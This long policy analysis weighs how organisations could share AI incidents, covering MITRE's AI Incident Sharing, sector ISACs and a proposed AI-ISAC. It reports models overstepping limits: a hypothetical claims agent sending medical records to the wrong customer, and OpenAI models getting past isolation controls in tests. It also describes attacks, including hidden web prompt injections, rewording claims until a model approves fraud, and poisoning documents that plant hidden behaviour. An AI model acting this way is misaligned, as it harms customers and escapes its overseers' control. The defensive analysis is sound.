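Digital signatures help with part of this problem by letting a user check that a model file is the one its publisher released. OASIS Open announced guidance on signing model files in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Signatures don't help if the publisher is the attacker. Foundjem and colleagues found that certain model hubs and software libraries lack effective ways to track problems and pass on fixes. Bad copies may therefore stay in use long after a hub deletes the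 original, in which case their hashes would also remain useful.

**The hostile prompt.** Researchers at X-Labs found ten prompts hidden on live websites for AI agents to read. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* lists some of the domains as indicators. Birch can block those today, but the list will go out of date, as such lists do. It is harder to say whether the prompts would work on Birch's own model. McHugh notes that success depends on the model and the software around it and can vary between attempts, so he recommends recording a range of success rates instead of a yes or no. Even a prompt that failed in testing, like the one in Skynet, may be worth sharing, because someone else may try the same idea with better wording.

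**The agent.** Suppose Alder's claims agent can read customer files and send email, and it sends one claimant's medical records to another. It uses its own account and tools, and no attacker is involved. Birch could search its own systems only for actions like the agent's, and only if it logs them.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. They think the same list could also be used when the AI itself caused the incident. The list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, everything it read or changed, and the person or agent it acted for. It also separates the tools the agent could have used from the ones it did use, and the freedom it officially had from the freedom it had in practice. Those differences matter to Birch, so if Alder's agent could send email but was supposed to ask first, Birch should check whether its own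 agent does ask.

They list the question of whether one agent's failure will recur elsewhere as an open research problem. Harm may come from how components interact even when each works as intended, so Birch could use the same model as Alder without having the same problem. The evidence may also disappear. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attack that builds up slowly could take longer than that to notice.

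### No patch, no identifier, no signature

In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organizations proposed SAFE, a scheme for confidential reports of AI incidents. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on why existing methods don't suit AI incidents. When a model uses access it should not have reached, Krell said, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He added that agent failures often have no signature either, because they are behaviours that vary from run to run.

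Krell argued for a new channel but did not claim that organizations cannot share agent failures as cyber data at all. That stronger conclusion depends on three claims, some weaker than others.

The claim about patches is partly right. Birch could fix its document reader with an update, but no update reliably stops a language model from following a bad instruction. McHugh reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has argued this risk may never go away, because current models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Even if the model never improves, Alder can take away the agent's permission to email medical records or have a person approve each message. Defenders have also always shared information about problems that have no patch, such as phishing, where warnings are useful even though no update stops clerks from opening attachments.

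Krell's claim about identifiers is wrong for many agent flaws. Pustozerova and colleagues list CVE numbers for flaws in GitHub Copilot, Copilot Studio and other products. One is EchoLeak, in which a hostile email could get Microsoft's Copilot to leak data. The claim holds for Alder's misdirected email, because the agent used permissions that Alder had given it and there may be no defective product to list. An incident database could still give the event a number. AVID lists *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* as AVID-2023-V015, and the AI Incident Database lists the misuse cases in Anthropic's report as Incident 1054. Assigning numbers is easier than deciding when two agent failures are similar enough to share one.

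The most serious difficulty is the lack of a stable signature. BinaryShield is decent evidence that software can match prompts by meaning when the wording changes, but there is no comparable result here for an agent's actions. ATT&CK shows that defenders can describe behaviour without a fixed string of text, but a description of an agent's behaviour may be very broad. "The agent opened 200 customer files in an hour" could describe theft or routine work. Raw logs make this worse because they may record only that an agent clicked on part of a screen, when an analyst needs to know that it approved a payment.

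### What to share about an agent instead

The Linux Foundation, which published the SAFE proposal, suggests the scheme could issue reusable tests, detection rules and recommended configurations. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for standard ways to describe incidents and near misses. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable, because the news never covers an agent that probes a boundary and fails.

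In Alder's case, the behavioural pattern might be an agent attaching a file from one claim to a message about another. Birch could write a rule for that if its logs record which claim each file and message belongs to.

A test would be more useful, I would guess, if the failure depends on the model.

Alder could build a mock claims system with invented customers and publish the task that led to the mistake. Birch could then run its own agent through the task a hundred times and count the failures, without first having to work out whether Alder's problem generalizes. Birch would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the tools. If the task described an attack, Alder would have to keep it from people who might carry out that attack.

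The missing control is the simplest fact to share. The agent could send medical records outside the company without anyone's approval. Birch can check in an afternoon whether its own agent has the same gap, whichever model it uses, and the warning stays useful until Birch closes the gap.

The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for sharing hashes or prompts. Pustozerova and colleagues collected expert opinion and did not test whether a second organization could act on the reports they describe. They also point out that a compromised agent might alter its logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme might design an attack that it doesn't capture. Their full list includes every message and the tokens an agent uses to log in, which Alder could not reasonably send to a competitor. They accept that an organization will need to log far more than it discloses, but do not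 specify which of the logged data it should disclose.

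## How MITRE's AI Incident Sharing works

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative takes reports of AI incidents in confidence and passes anonymized versions to a group of trusted contributors. An organization reporting an incident has to select a few facts from a large volume of logs, and MITRE's web form partly determines which ones.

### Who can report, and what counts as an incident

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing on October 2, 2024, and anyone can submit a report (MITRE, 2024). MITRE wanted reports of "attacks or accidents" involving systems that contain AI, so Alder could report a fraudster fooling its claims model or its claims agent sending one customer's medical records to another. It could also report an attack that harmed nobody. In a presentation on the project, Liaghati and Baker (2024), who then led ATLAS and MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, asked companies to submit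 successful red-team exercises as well.

The initiative seems to suit attacks better than accidents. Part of the record describes the attacker, and ATLAS has no codes for accidents. The audit of reporting forms in *FLARE-AI* lists MITRE's form, as of July 2025, as a way to report adversarial incidents.

There is also an argument for keeping security and safety incidents apart. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that security specialists and people who work on safety in general have different priorities and methods, and that imposing one group's rules on the other slows adoption. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents and to label them as such. If McGregor is right, MITRE might get more reports of accidents by giving them a separate form.

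### One report, from Alder to Birch

Suppose someone finds a way to get Alder's claims model to approve claims for undamaged phones. Over three weeks in May, they file 340 small claims, rewording the description each time, until they find a phrase that gets claims approved without human review. They collect on 61 of the claims before an auditor notices the phrase.

The project team, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, name four kinds of information that help others defend themselves: the affected AI artifacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how somebody detected the incident. An invented record of the phone fraud might look like this:

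| Part of the record | What Alder enters | What Birch might receive |
|---|---|---|
| AI artifacts | Claims model, version 4, which Alder built from an open language model. Training data intact. | A text classifier built from an open language model |
| System and users | Alder's online claims portal. 61 false claims paid, about $30,000. No customer data lost. | An insurer's online claims system. Small financial loss. |
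| Attacker | Nine accounts, all opened in the same week. Identity unknown. | Several new accounts, identity unknown |
| Detection | An auditor saw the same odd phrase in 14 approved claims | A person noticed repeated wording. No automatic alert. |

The right-hand column is a guess, since Colter and colleagues describe the shared data only as "appropriately sanitized and technically focused". Whether such a version would hide Alder's identity is a separate question. Birch would still learn from it that Alder's automatic checks had missed bursts of near-identical claims from new accounts, and could look for similar bursts. But Birch would not get the phrase itself, which is the only thing it could search for today.

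Alder does not have to fill in every field. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, Liaghati said that MITRE deliberately kept the number of required fields small so that more people would report. Incomplete reports are less useful, though. If Alder skipped the last row, for instance, Birch would learn that a fraud had happened but not how to notice one.

Colter and colleagues based the form on a STIX 2.1 bundle. A STIX record consists of separate objects joined by links, and a bundle is a file that holds a set of these objects. For the phone fraud, separate objects could describe the incident, Alder and the ATLAS technique Evade AI Model, and links could show that the incident hit Alder and involved that technique. The team had also put ATLAS into STIX 2.1, so a record can link directly to an ATLAS entry. A security team's existing software could in principle read the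 record, and MITRE could remove the object for Alder before passing on the rest.

STIX wasn't designed for AI, though. The incident object in version 2.1 holds little more than a name and a description, and the standard has no object for a model or a training set. MITRE therefore has to add its own fields or leave those details in free text, which is harder for software to search and more likely to reveal Alder's name by accident.

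### What MITRE does with the report

Alder sends its report under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps it in a protected database. According to Liaghati, MITRE sanitizes and anonymizes what it receives so that companies don't have to worry about their reputations. It can then share the anonymized record with the trusted group, or combine many records to show trends.

At the launch, MITRE had worked more on collecting reports than on delivering them. Liaghati and Baker showed a dashboard of trends but labelled it "notional", and they were still looking for companies to test the submission system. They also asked what information organizations would want to receive.

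Birch gets Alder's report only if Birch belongs to the trusted group. To join, an organization submits an incident, and MITRE then considers the organization for membership. IT Brew described membership as the reward for a report, but MITRE promised only to consider the organization. Neither explained who decides, on what grounds, or how long the decision takes.

The rule gives organizations a reason to contribute, and it keeps out those that only want to read. It also creates a problem for Birch, which could use the warning but has had no AI incident to submit. Birch could get access by attacking its own system and reporting the exercise, if MITRE still accepts those.

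### When a report becomes a public case study

Most of the cases that outsiders can read reach MITRE as proposed case studies rather than confidential incident reports. Liaghati and Baker list the two as separate ways to help. Alder can write a case study and propose it for the ATLAS catalogue if it wants every insurer to know about the phone fraud. If it submits only the incident form, the public may never hear of the fraud, and MITRE has not announced a date or threshold at which a confidential report becomes a public case.

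Confidential reports might still influence ATLAS. The project's original stated aims included expanding ATLAS through incident sharing and basing new mitigations on documented incidents (Sundar, *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, 2024). Suppose four members report frauds like Alder's. MITRE could add a sub-technique for rewording a request until a model approves it without describing any of the four cases, so outsiders couldn't tell where the entry came from.

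The one visible trace of a submission is a new case study that MITRE credits to a user in its September 2025 notes. MITRE doesn't specify whether the user sent it through the confidential form or proposed it openly, so it is weak evidence that the confidential route leads to case studies.

### How the Secure AI project changed

AI Incident Sharing came out of Secure AI, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started on June 11, 2024. MITRE lists 16 collaborators for that first phase, including the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's ISAC. They built on two years of incident sharing within the ATLAS community, and the website was running by September.

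Incident sharing was still a priority in the next phase. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set four goals for the year: to "expedite" the sharing of anonymized information about attacks and failures, expand ATLAS, produce reproducible vulnerability reports, and write playbooks for testing AI systems. Seventeen members took part, making the project the Center's largest so far.

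The published results of that phase are mostly about ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter describe easier ways to propose techniques and case studies, and a first "Rapid Response Report" on an emerging threat, presumably MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw. They do not mention AI Incident Sharing. Sundar also does not include it in the goals for 2026 set out in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (2026). Those goals are to expand ATLAS and add ways to detect attacks, build tools for security teams, and study how attackers use AI.

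MITRE has not announced an end to the initiative. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* invites organizations to take part in the platform, and the Center's web page for the project, *Secure AI*, asks for contributions of incident data. MITRE may regard the site as a finished service that no longer needs a research goal. But the Center has put visible effort into a quicker kind of warning, the Rapid Response Report, which doesn't depend on confidential reports.

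The Center's funding could affect how much attention incident sharing gets, because companies pay for its research and choose which projects to join. If they prefer work on new ATLAS techniques to a reporting service, the Center has an incentive to prioritize that work. However, none of its public documents gives this as the reason for the change in goals.

### How far the comparison with CVE holds

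MITRE presents the initiative as related to its CVE list, which it runs for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. This is a fair claim about MITRE's experience, since it has spent more than 25 years getting rival companies to describe flaws in the same way. MITRE doesn't compete with those companies or regulate them, which should make it easier for Alder to send it a report.

The records have much less in common. A CVE entry is public and names a product. Birch can look up the number, check whether it uses that product and install the fix, and a researcher who doubts the entry can test the product for the flaw. An AI incident record describes an incident at an organization whose name MITRE removes, so Birch can't ask Alder follow-up questions. Nobody outside MITRE can check whether the report is true or whether two records describe the same attack.

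Anonymizing a record can also remove the product's name. Suppose Alder had bought its claims model from a vendor that also supplies Birch. The vendor's name would be the most useful fact in the record for Birch, but if the vendor had only three customers, the name would also come close to identifying Alder. This conflict rarely arises with CVE, because an entry doesn't need to mention any victim.

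The two also serve different purposes, and an attack campaign called ShadowRay shows why a defender might want both. Ray is software for running AI jobs across many computers. Its default settings let anyone who could reach one of its interfaces run jobs without permission. The problem is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but people disputed whether it was a flaw or a feature, and security scans left it out. Attackers used it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time were worth almost $1 billion. Early reports from a few victims could have shown that criminals were exploiting the settings, whether or not they counted as a flaw.

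Many AI incidents, like Alder's misdirected email, will never have a CVE entry. In 2024 MITRE was working with CVE's AI working group on posts to clarify which AI problems belong on the list. It was also updating CWE, a companion list of general types of weakness, which gained an entry for failing to check the output of generative AI. Alder's phone fraud might fit neither list, because the model behaved as it was trained to and somebody found wording that it handled badly.

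MITRE also compares AI Incident Sharing to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a database it runs for finding hazards in aviation. ASIAS is closer in purpose because airlines contribute data about events as well as faults. But airlines fly a fairly small number of aircraft types, so one airline's close call often matters to another, while one company's trouble with an AI agent may not predict another's.

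CVE also shows that a service can become essential and still depend on one contract. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding for the list was about to lapse, and told KrebsOnSecurity that it would add no new entries after April 16 (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA extended the contract hours before it lapsed, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, blamed contract administration and denied that money was short. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry, as Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. The episode does not directly affect AI Incident Sharing, which came from a privately funded center.

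### What outsiders can learn about its results

MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received, how many organizations belong to the trusted group, or how many records it has sent them. The headline figures in the 2025 Impact Report cover the Center as a whole and do not include a count of AI incidents. They are 52 research projects in six years, more than 50 members and data contributors, and over 1,100 researchers in 38 countries.

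Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the exchange is busy or almost empty. Alder can't judge whether joining the group by submitting a report would bring it regular, useful warnings or none at all. Outsiders also can't work out how long MITRE takes to pass on a report, although it promised "rapid" sharing.

To judge whether the initiative works, an outsider would need to know how often a recipient changed a setting, found an intruder or blocked an attack because of a report. A large number of submissions would not show this, because a hundred reports could come from one security company advertising its red team, and the trusted group might ignore all of them.

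Public databases built from press reports are easier to assess, but they collect a different kind of evidence. Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The OECD runs a largely automated tracker that was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Anyone can count these entries and trace them to a news story, but the journalists rarely have access to the model or its logs. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University identified second-hand accounts and missing details about the systems as weaknesses of current AI incident records in a talk at a May workshop, according to the program, NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Alder's staff could supply first-hand accounts and those missing details privately through MITRE's form.

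Other specialists still write as if the need were unmet. Nineteen months after MITRE launched a confidential submission system, Turri recommended developing such systems. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incident data had not materialized. A month later, *AI Security Priorities* listed among its suggested projects privacy-preserving ways to share incidents and a dedicated organization for sharing AI security information. This is only indirect evidence about MITRE's initiative, and a confidential exchange could be useful to its members without attracting much notice. Still, it would be surprising if a large and active one had so little visible effect on the field's plans.

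MITRE could answer part of the question by publishing a yearly total of reports (split into attacks, accidents and exercises), the number of member organizations, and the median time between receiving a report and sending it out. None of these figures would identify Alder or anyone else.

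## Sector ISACs and the proposal for an AI-ISAC

Alder could also report the phone fraud to an ISAC. The obvious choice for an insurer is FS-ISAC, which serves the financial industry. Existing ISACs already deal with AI to some extent, but in July 2025 the US government proposed a new one, the AI-ISAC, for threats to AI security in every critical industry. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have set it up.

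### How an ISAC works

Suppose Alder and Birch both belong to FS-ISAC, and Alder sends it the subject line, hash and server address from the malicious email. An analyst there checks the details, compares them with reports from other members, and writes an alert that explains the attack and how to block it. Birch's staff read the alert, and Birch's firewall receives the address from an automatic feed.

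ISACs also warn members about threats that no member has reported. Health-ISAC, for example, produces daily reports from public sources. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, a post by IT-ISAC, the ISAC for technology companies, says one of an ISAC's key roles is to look at every threat its members face and tell them which to deal with first. That helps members such as a small insurer with two security analysts, who can't investigate everything.

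Membership fees usually pay for much of this work. *AI Security Priorities* describes fees as standard practice in established sectors, along with an expectation that members will contribute information. Fees alone don't stop members from reading reports without contributing any. Birch would pay the same whether it sent fifty reports a year or none, so it could use everyone else's warnings and keep its own break-ins quiet. A sharing body can tie benefits to reporting, as MITRE does by asking anyone who wants to join its trusted group to submit an incident.

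IT-ISAC also has a technical committee and special interest groups where analysts from different companies discuss what they have seen. The ISACs exchange information with one another through the National Council of ISACs, so a warning that starts at a bank can reach a hospital. IT-ISAC calls this exchange robust but gives no figures for it.

According to IT-ISAC, government officials already have trusted ways to give ISACs sensitive intelligence, and ISACs have ways to send theirs back. Joint meetings may become less frank, though. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to hold them through a council called CIPAC, which gave participants some legal protection for what they said, but DHS left that protection out of the replacement, ANCHOR-CI. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's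 chief security officer, objected that companies had relied on the protection when they discussed their weaknesses.

An ISAC also needs its members' trust, which takes time to build. Denise Anderson, who now runs Health-ISAC, said on a panel at the RSAC 2026 security conference that banks in FS-ISAC's early days were reluctant to put their names on what they shared, which discouraged other banks from sharing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The ISAC made sharing easier, she said, and members shared more when they saw who was taking part.

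Some members eventually did more than exchange warnings. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran were flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic, and they hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as one of their targets. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it get running again, which is help that an incident database could not have provided.

### What existing ISACs do about AI

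AI affects an ISAC's work in three main ways. Attackers may target a member's AI system, as in Alder's phone fraud. They may also use AI to attack a member's ordinary computers, for instance by having a language model write the email that fools Alder's clerk. The ISAC's own analysts may use AI to sort reports and write alerts. ISACs have publicly said much more about how attackers and their own analysts use AI than about attacks on members' AI systems.

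IT-ISAC has forums dedicated to AI-related threats, and its committees and groups often discuss the subject in their meetings. But its post calls AI "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal" and compares it with phishing and customized malware. That comparison fits an email written by a language model, but not the phone fraud, in which people wrote the claims and used them to fool an AI model.

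FS-ISAC shows the clearest sign of work on attacks against AI systems, having taken part in MITRE's Secure AI project. Major US banks have reported that unauthorized AI agents are getting into customer accounts, according to a November letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). These incidents are hard for FS-ISAC's members to classify because in some cases a bank can't tell whether the customer or a criminal sent the agent.

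FS-ISAC is a natural place for banks to share what they learn about rogue AI agents. One bank might notice that rogue agents open the payment page within a second of logging in, and another could check whether its customers' legitimate agents do the same. But the companies that make the agents may have the best evidence, since they could check whose account started a session. If those companies don't belong to FS-ISAC, the banks need another way to ask them.

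The RSAC panel mainly discussed the ISACs' own use of AI. Health-ISAC is looking into whether AI can speed up its alerts and help compile its daily reports. John Denning, FS-ISAC's chief information security officer, stressed that members need advice they can carry out. Pam Lindemoen of RH-ISAC, which serves retailers and hotels, was the most sceptical, worrying that AI analysis could break the chain of custody (the record of where information came from and who has handled it). Lindemoen had also seen no product on the market that people trusted.

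Suppose an AI model at FS-ISAC combines Alder's report with one from a bank and mistakenly adds the address of a harmless payment company. Birch blocks the address and can't pay claims for an afternoon. If nobody can trace where the address came from, Birch may stop loading the feed and get the next genuine warning too late. Lindemoen's concern seems justified for alerts that go straight into a firewall. It matters less when AI only summarizes public news for an analyst, who can check the original story.

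Anderson, who also chairs the National Council of ISACs, said the council was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. The group would share good practice on using AI responsibly, so it would not necessarily collect incidents. In Cybersecurity Dive's report of the discussion, none of the three panellists described a service for reports about members' AI systems. An ISAC could still accept such a report through its ordinary channels, but it is harder to judge from outside whether its analysts would know what to do with a tampered model.

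### The Multi-State ISAC's loss of federal money

The Multi-State ISAC serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it, and for years the federal government paid for most of what its members received. That funding ended in September 2025, and the center moved to paid memberships.

The change is hardest on the governments that most need help. Many local governments have fewer than five employees dedicated to security, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A large state can pay a fee out of its security budget, but a town with one part-time IT employee might drop out. The other members would then hear nothing about attacks on that town, so an attacker could try out a new method there first.

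In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI that involves the Multi-State ISAC. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. This could save time for a very small security team. The pilot will test whether AI helps these organizations, but it doesn't replace the lost funding.

An AI-ISAC would face the same choice about funding. If the government paid, one budget decision could close it or force it to start charging. MITRE nearly had a similar problem with the CVE list in 2025. If members paid equal fees, a clinic that uses a single AI model to sort appointments would probably not join. A few large AI developers could easily pay for everyone, but then the centre's analysts would depend on companies whose products they might have to warn members about. Fees that rise with a member's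 size seem the least bad option, and they fit Lindemoen's view that large companies have something like a duty to help smaller teams.

### What the government proposed

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025, called on DHS to work with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director to establish an AI-ISAC. The centre would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking, energy and healthcare. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

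A private organization took the name AI-ISAC in December 2023, about a year and a half before the government's plan. The two are separate, so news about one is not evidence of progress on the other.

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, gave the fullest public account of the government's progress. He told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was making its way through the government. There was no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that Andersen considered the balance between government and industry leadership the most important thing to settle, and that he did not want to copy something companies already had.

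Andersen also hoped to get the centre right so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group". Six months after that remark, technology organizations proposed SAFE, which looks a lot like such a group. They might have proposed it even if the AI-ISAC had existed, since a government-backed centre doesn't suit every kind of report.

No later document appears to show that the government chose any of the memo's options. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still recommended creating an AI-focused ISAC. A month later, an open letter covered in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) asked governments to strengthen their channels for sharing threat intelligence that defenders can act on, and asked technology and security companies to share more with one another. More than sixteen months after the Action Plan, there is still no AI-ISAC for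 Alder to apply to.

### The case for a dedicated centre

*AI Security Priorities* makes the most detailed argument for a new centre. Researchers at the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organizations wrote it with input from more than 20 leaders and specialists. They began by interviewing senior people in the field about which problems they considered important. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the list at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each item would be to carry out.

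Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The importance score is the average of the experts' ratings. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance with the effort required and the amount of work already under way, so an important item can rank lower if it is difficult or others are already working on it.

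These rankings are decent evidence that people in the field want more sharing, but weaker evidence for an AI-ISAC. The listed item was to build "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing, which could mean an ISAC, a government-run forum or an arrangement among companies. Individual specialists wrote the detailed argument afterwards, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. With only fourteen participants, a different group might also have produced a different order.

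Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the agenda. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another researcher co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists recommendations that could bring these companies business, such as standards for security testing and audits. Information sharing isn't among them, though the list isn't presented as complete. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

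The argument for an AI-ISAC begins with the claim that existing channels miss AI incidents. According to *AI Security Priorities*, they were not designed to collect these incidents consistently, remove sensitive details and share the rest with competing AI developers and the companies that use their models. As a result, other organizations often don't learn about a failure until it happens again.

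Alder's phone fraud partly supports this. FS-ISAC could warn Birch, which is the most urgent task. But Alder built its claims model from an open language model, and a hospital might use the same open model to decide which patients to see first. The hospital would hear about the fraud only if somebody at FS-ISAC realized it mattered outside finance and passed it on. The open model's developer might never hear of it.

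Sector ISACs are less suited to incidents that begin at an AI developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during security tests and compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) summarizes what the two companies disclosed. A retailers' ISAC would have little reason to collect this information, but other AI developers would want to know which control failed, ideally before running a similar test.

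But OpenAI and Hugging Face both spoke publicly about what happened, so others could learn something without a new centre. The claim is more convincing for near misses, which outsiders rarely hear about. *AI Security Priorities* gives no count of the incidents that existing channels miss, and one would be difficult to produce because the incidents that matter most for this argument were never reported.

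Another premise is that a small number of AI developers hold most of the knowledge needed to protect advanced models. Few rules or habits govern how they share it with each other or with their customers. Analysts who understand both machine learning and computer security are also scarce. If every sector ISAC tried to hire two, some would fail, but one centre could employ a few and serve everyone.

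This seems right about the analysts, but it doesn't show that the developers need an ISAC. A handful of companies could meet in their own group, and some already do through the Frontier Model Forum. *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that group but finds gaps in its participation, security depth and day-to-day information sharing. A developers' group also does little for Alder, which lacks the expertise to handle the problem itself. The stronger version of the premise is that users and developers need to be in the same group.

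Another argument is that AI models and the ways people use them change quickly. A weakness found today may be irrelevant in a few months, so a warning has less time to be useful. This applies more to the wording of a hostile prompt than to a missing control.

Speed is also an argument against a new centre, at least in the short term, because somebody would first have to write its rules, hire analysts and persuade competitors to trust them. An existing ISAC such as FS-ISAC already has responsive members and can send them an urgent warning now. The argument that a new centre would be faster works best if the centre would operate for many years, and for information that the existing ISACs would handle slowly because they don't understand it.

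### The case for using existing ISACs

IT-ISAC supports sharing more intelligence about AI but sees no need for a new organization. Defenders don't have separate ISACs for phishing, malware or other methods of attack. An ISAC is useful because it considers them together and can tell members whether this week's bigger danger is a fake invoice or new AI-written malware. If a separate body handled everything involving AI, Alder would get two lists of priorities and have to combine them itself.

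IT-ISAC also points out that the government can already share what it knows. Officials already give sensitive intelligence to ISACs, and each ISAC can adapt a warning to its own industry. The same attack on a language model might cause a false payment at an insurer and a missed diagnosis at a hospital. Health-ISAC staff would know which of the hospital's systems to check first, but staff at a general AI centre might not.

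IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could compete with it for members and the government's attention. Still, its argument is a good one for attacks made with AI. A convincing email does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and Birch blocks it in the same way. The government could improve warnings about these attacks by sending more intelligence to ISACs that already have thousands of readers.

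The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. Defenders in every sector know how to deal with phishing, but most of an ISAC's analysts have probably never examined a tampered model. IT-ISAC writes of "AI-driven threats", while *AI Security Priorities* is mainly concerned with stolen models, poisoned training data and failures at AI developers, so they are partly discussing different problems. The government has not settled which problems the AI-ISAC is meant to address. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help with sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware as well as vulnerabilities in AI models.

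A compromise would be to set up a small team of AI specialists inside an existing body, perhaps IT-ISAC or the National Council of ISACs. FS-ISAC, for example, could send the team a suspicious model, get back an analysis, and write its own alert for insurers. This would use scarce experts efficiently and avoid a second list of priorities. But it would depend on AI developers being willing to join, or at least to answer the team's questions.

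### Would AI developers be members?

The Action Plan describes sharing across critical infrastructure sectors, but AI isn't one of the 16 sectors the government recognizes (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). If read narrowly, the plan would create a centre for banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI and leave out the companies that make it. Alder could report that its model had failed, but the model's developer, who would be best placed to explain the failure, might not receive the report.

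The government may not intend this. Andersen spoke of supporting the AI industry and getting the relationship with it right, and Cybersecurity Dive described the project as a centre for that industry. But neither the plan's stated purpose nor Andersen's remarks guarantee developers a place, and the memo listing the options isn't public.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend an AI-ISAC centred on frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, which would use it to exchange threat intelligence with national security agencies. They are concerned about secret tampering, and cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. So few documents would be hard to find among the billions of pages a developer might collect.

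An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign government had planted such documents on certain websites. A developer could then remove those sites from its training data, but only if somebody told it which ones. A developer might also find the documents first and give the agency a lead on who wrote them. A bank has little to add to this exchange and probably shouldn't see the classified parts, but it would need to know quickly if a model it used was compromised.

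Users and developers need some of the same information but not all of it. A single centre could serve both groups by giving members different levels of access. It could also have two parts, one for developers and security agencies and one for everyone else, with analysts deciding what to pass between them. Either design would be more complicated than a normal sector ISAC, whose members mostly run similar businesses.

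The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with the agency CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The Action Plan's wording would then cover AI developers, and the change could give them real-time threat intelligence and other federal services. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that the government could instead cover advanced models through existing sectors such as information technology. He also expected agencies to fight over the lead role if the government tried to assign it. Covering AI through the information technology sector would strengthen the case for giving the work to IT-ISAC.

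A centre that dealt only with computer security might cover too little, even if it included developers. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the next serious danger may be a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. Companies and officials have fairly well-developed channels for cyber threats, at least for unclassified information, but no established ones for biological threats. Hersman proposes a "fusion center" where government and developers would combine what they know about attempts to misuse AI.

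Hersman's account also suggests why developers might hesitate to join. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over a security concern that the company considered narrow, and Anthropic restored access at the end of the month. Hersman describes officials and the company inventing rules as they went along. A developer that saw this might worry that a confidential report about its own model would also lead to a forced withdrawal. It might also agree with Hersman that regular contact beforehand would have shortened the dispute.

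### Gold Eagle and the AI task force

In 2026 the government set up two bodies whose work partly overlaps. The first came from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the White House cyber director, the National Security Agency and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could take part voluntarily. The order doesn't mention an AI-ISAC.

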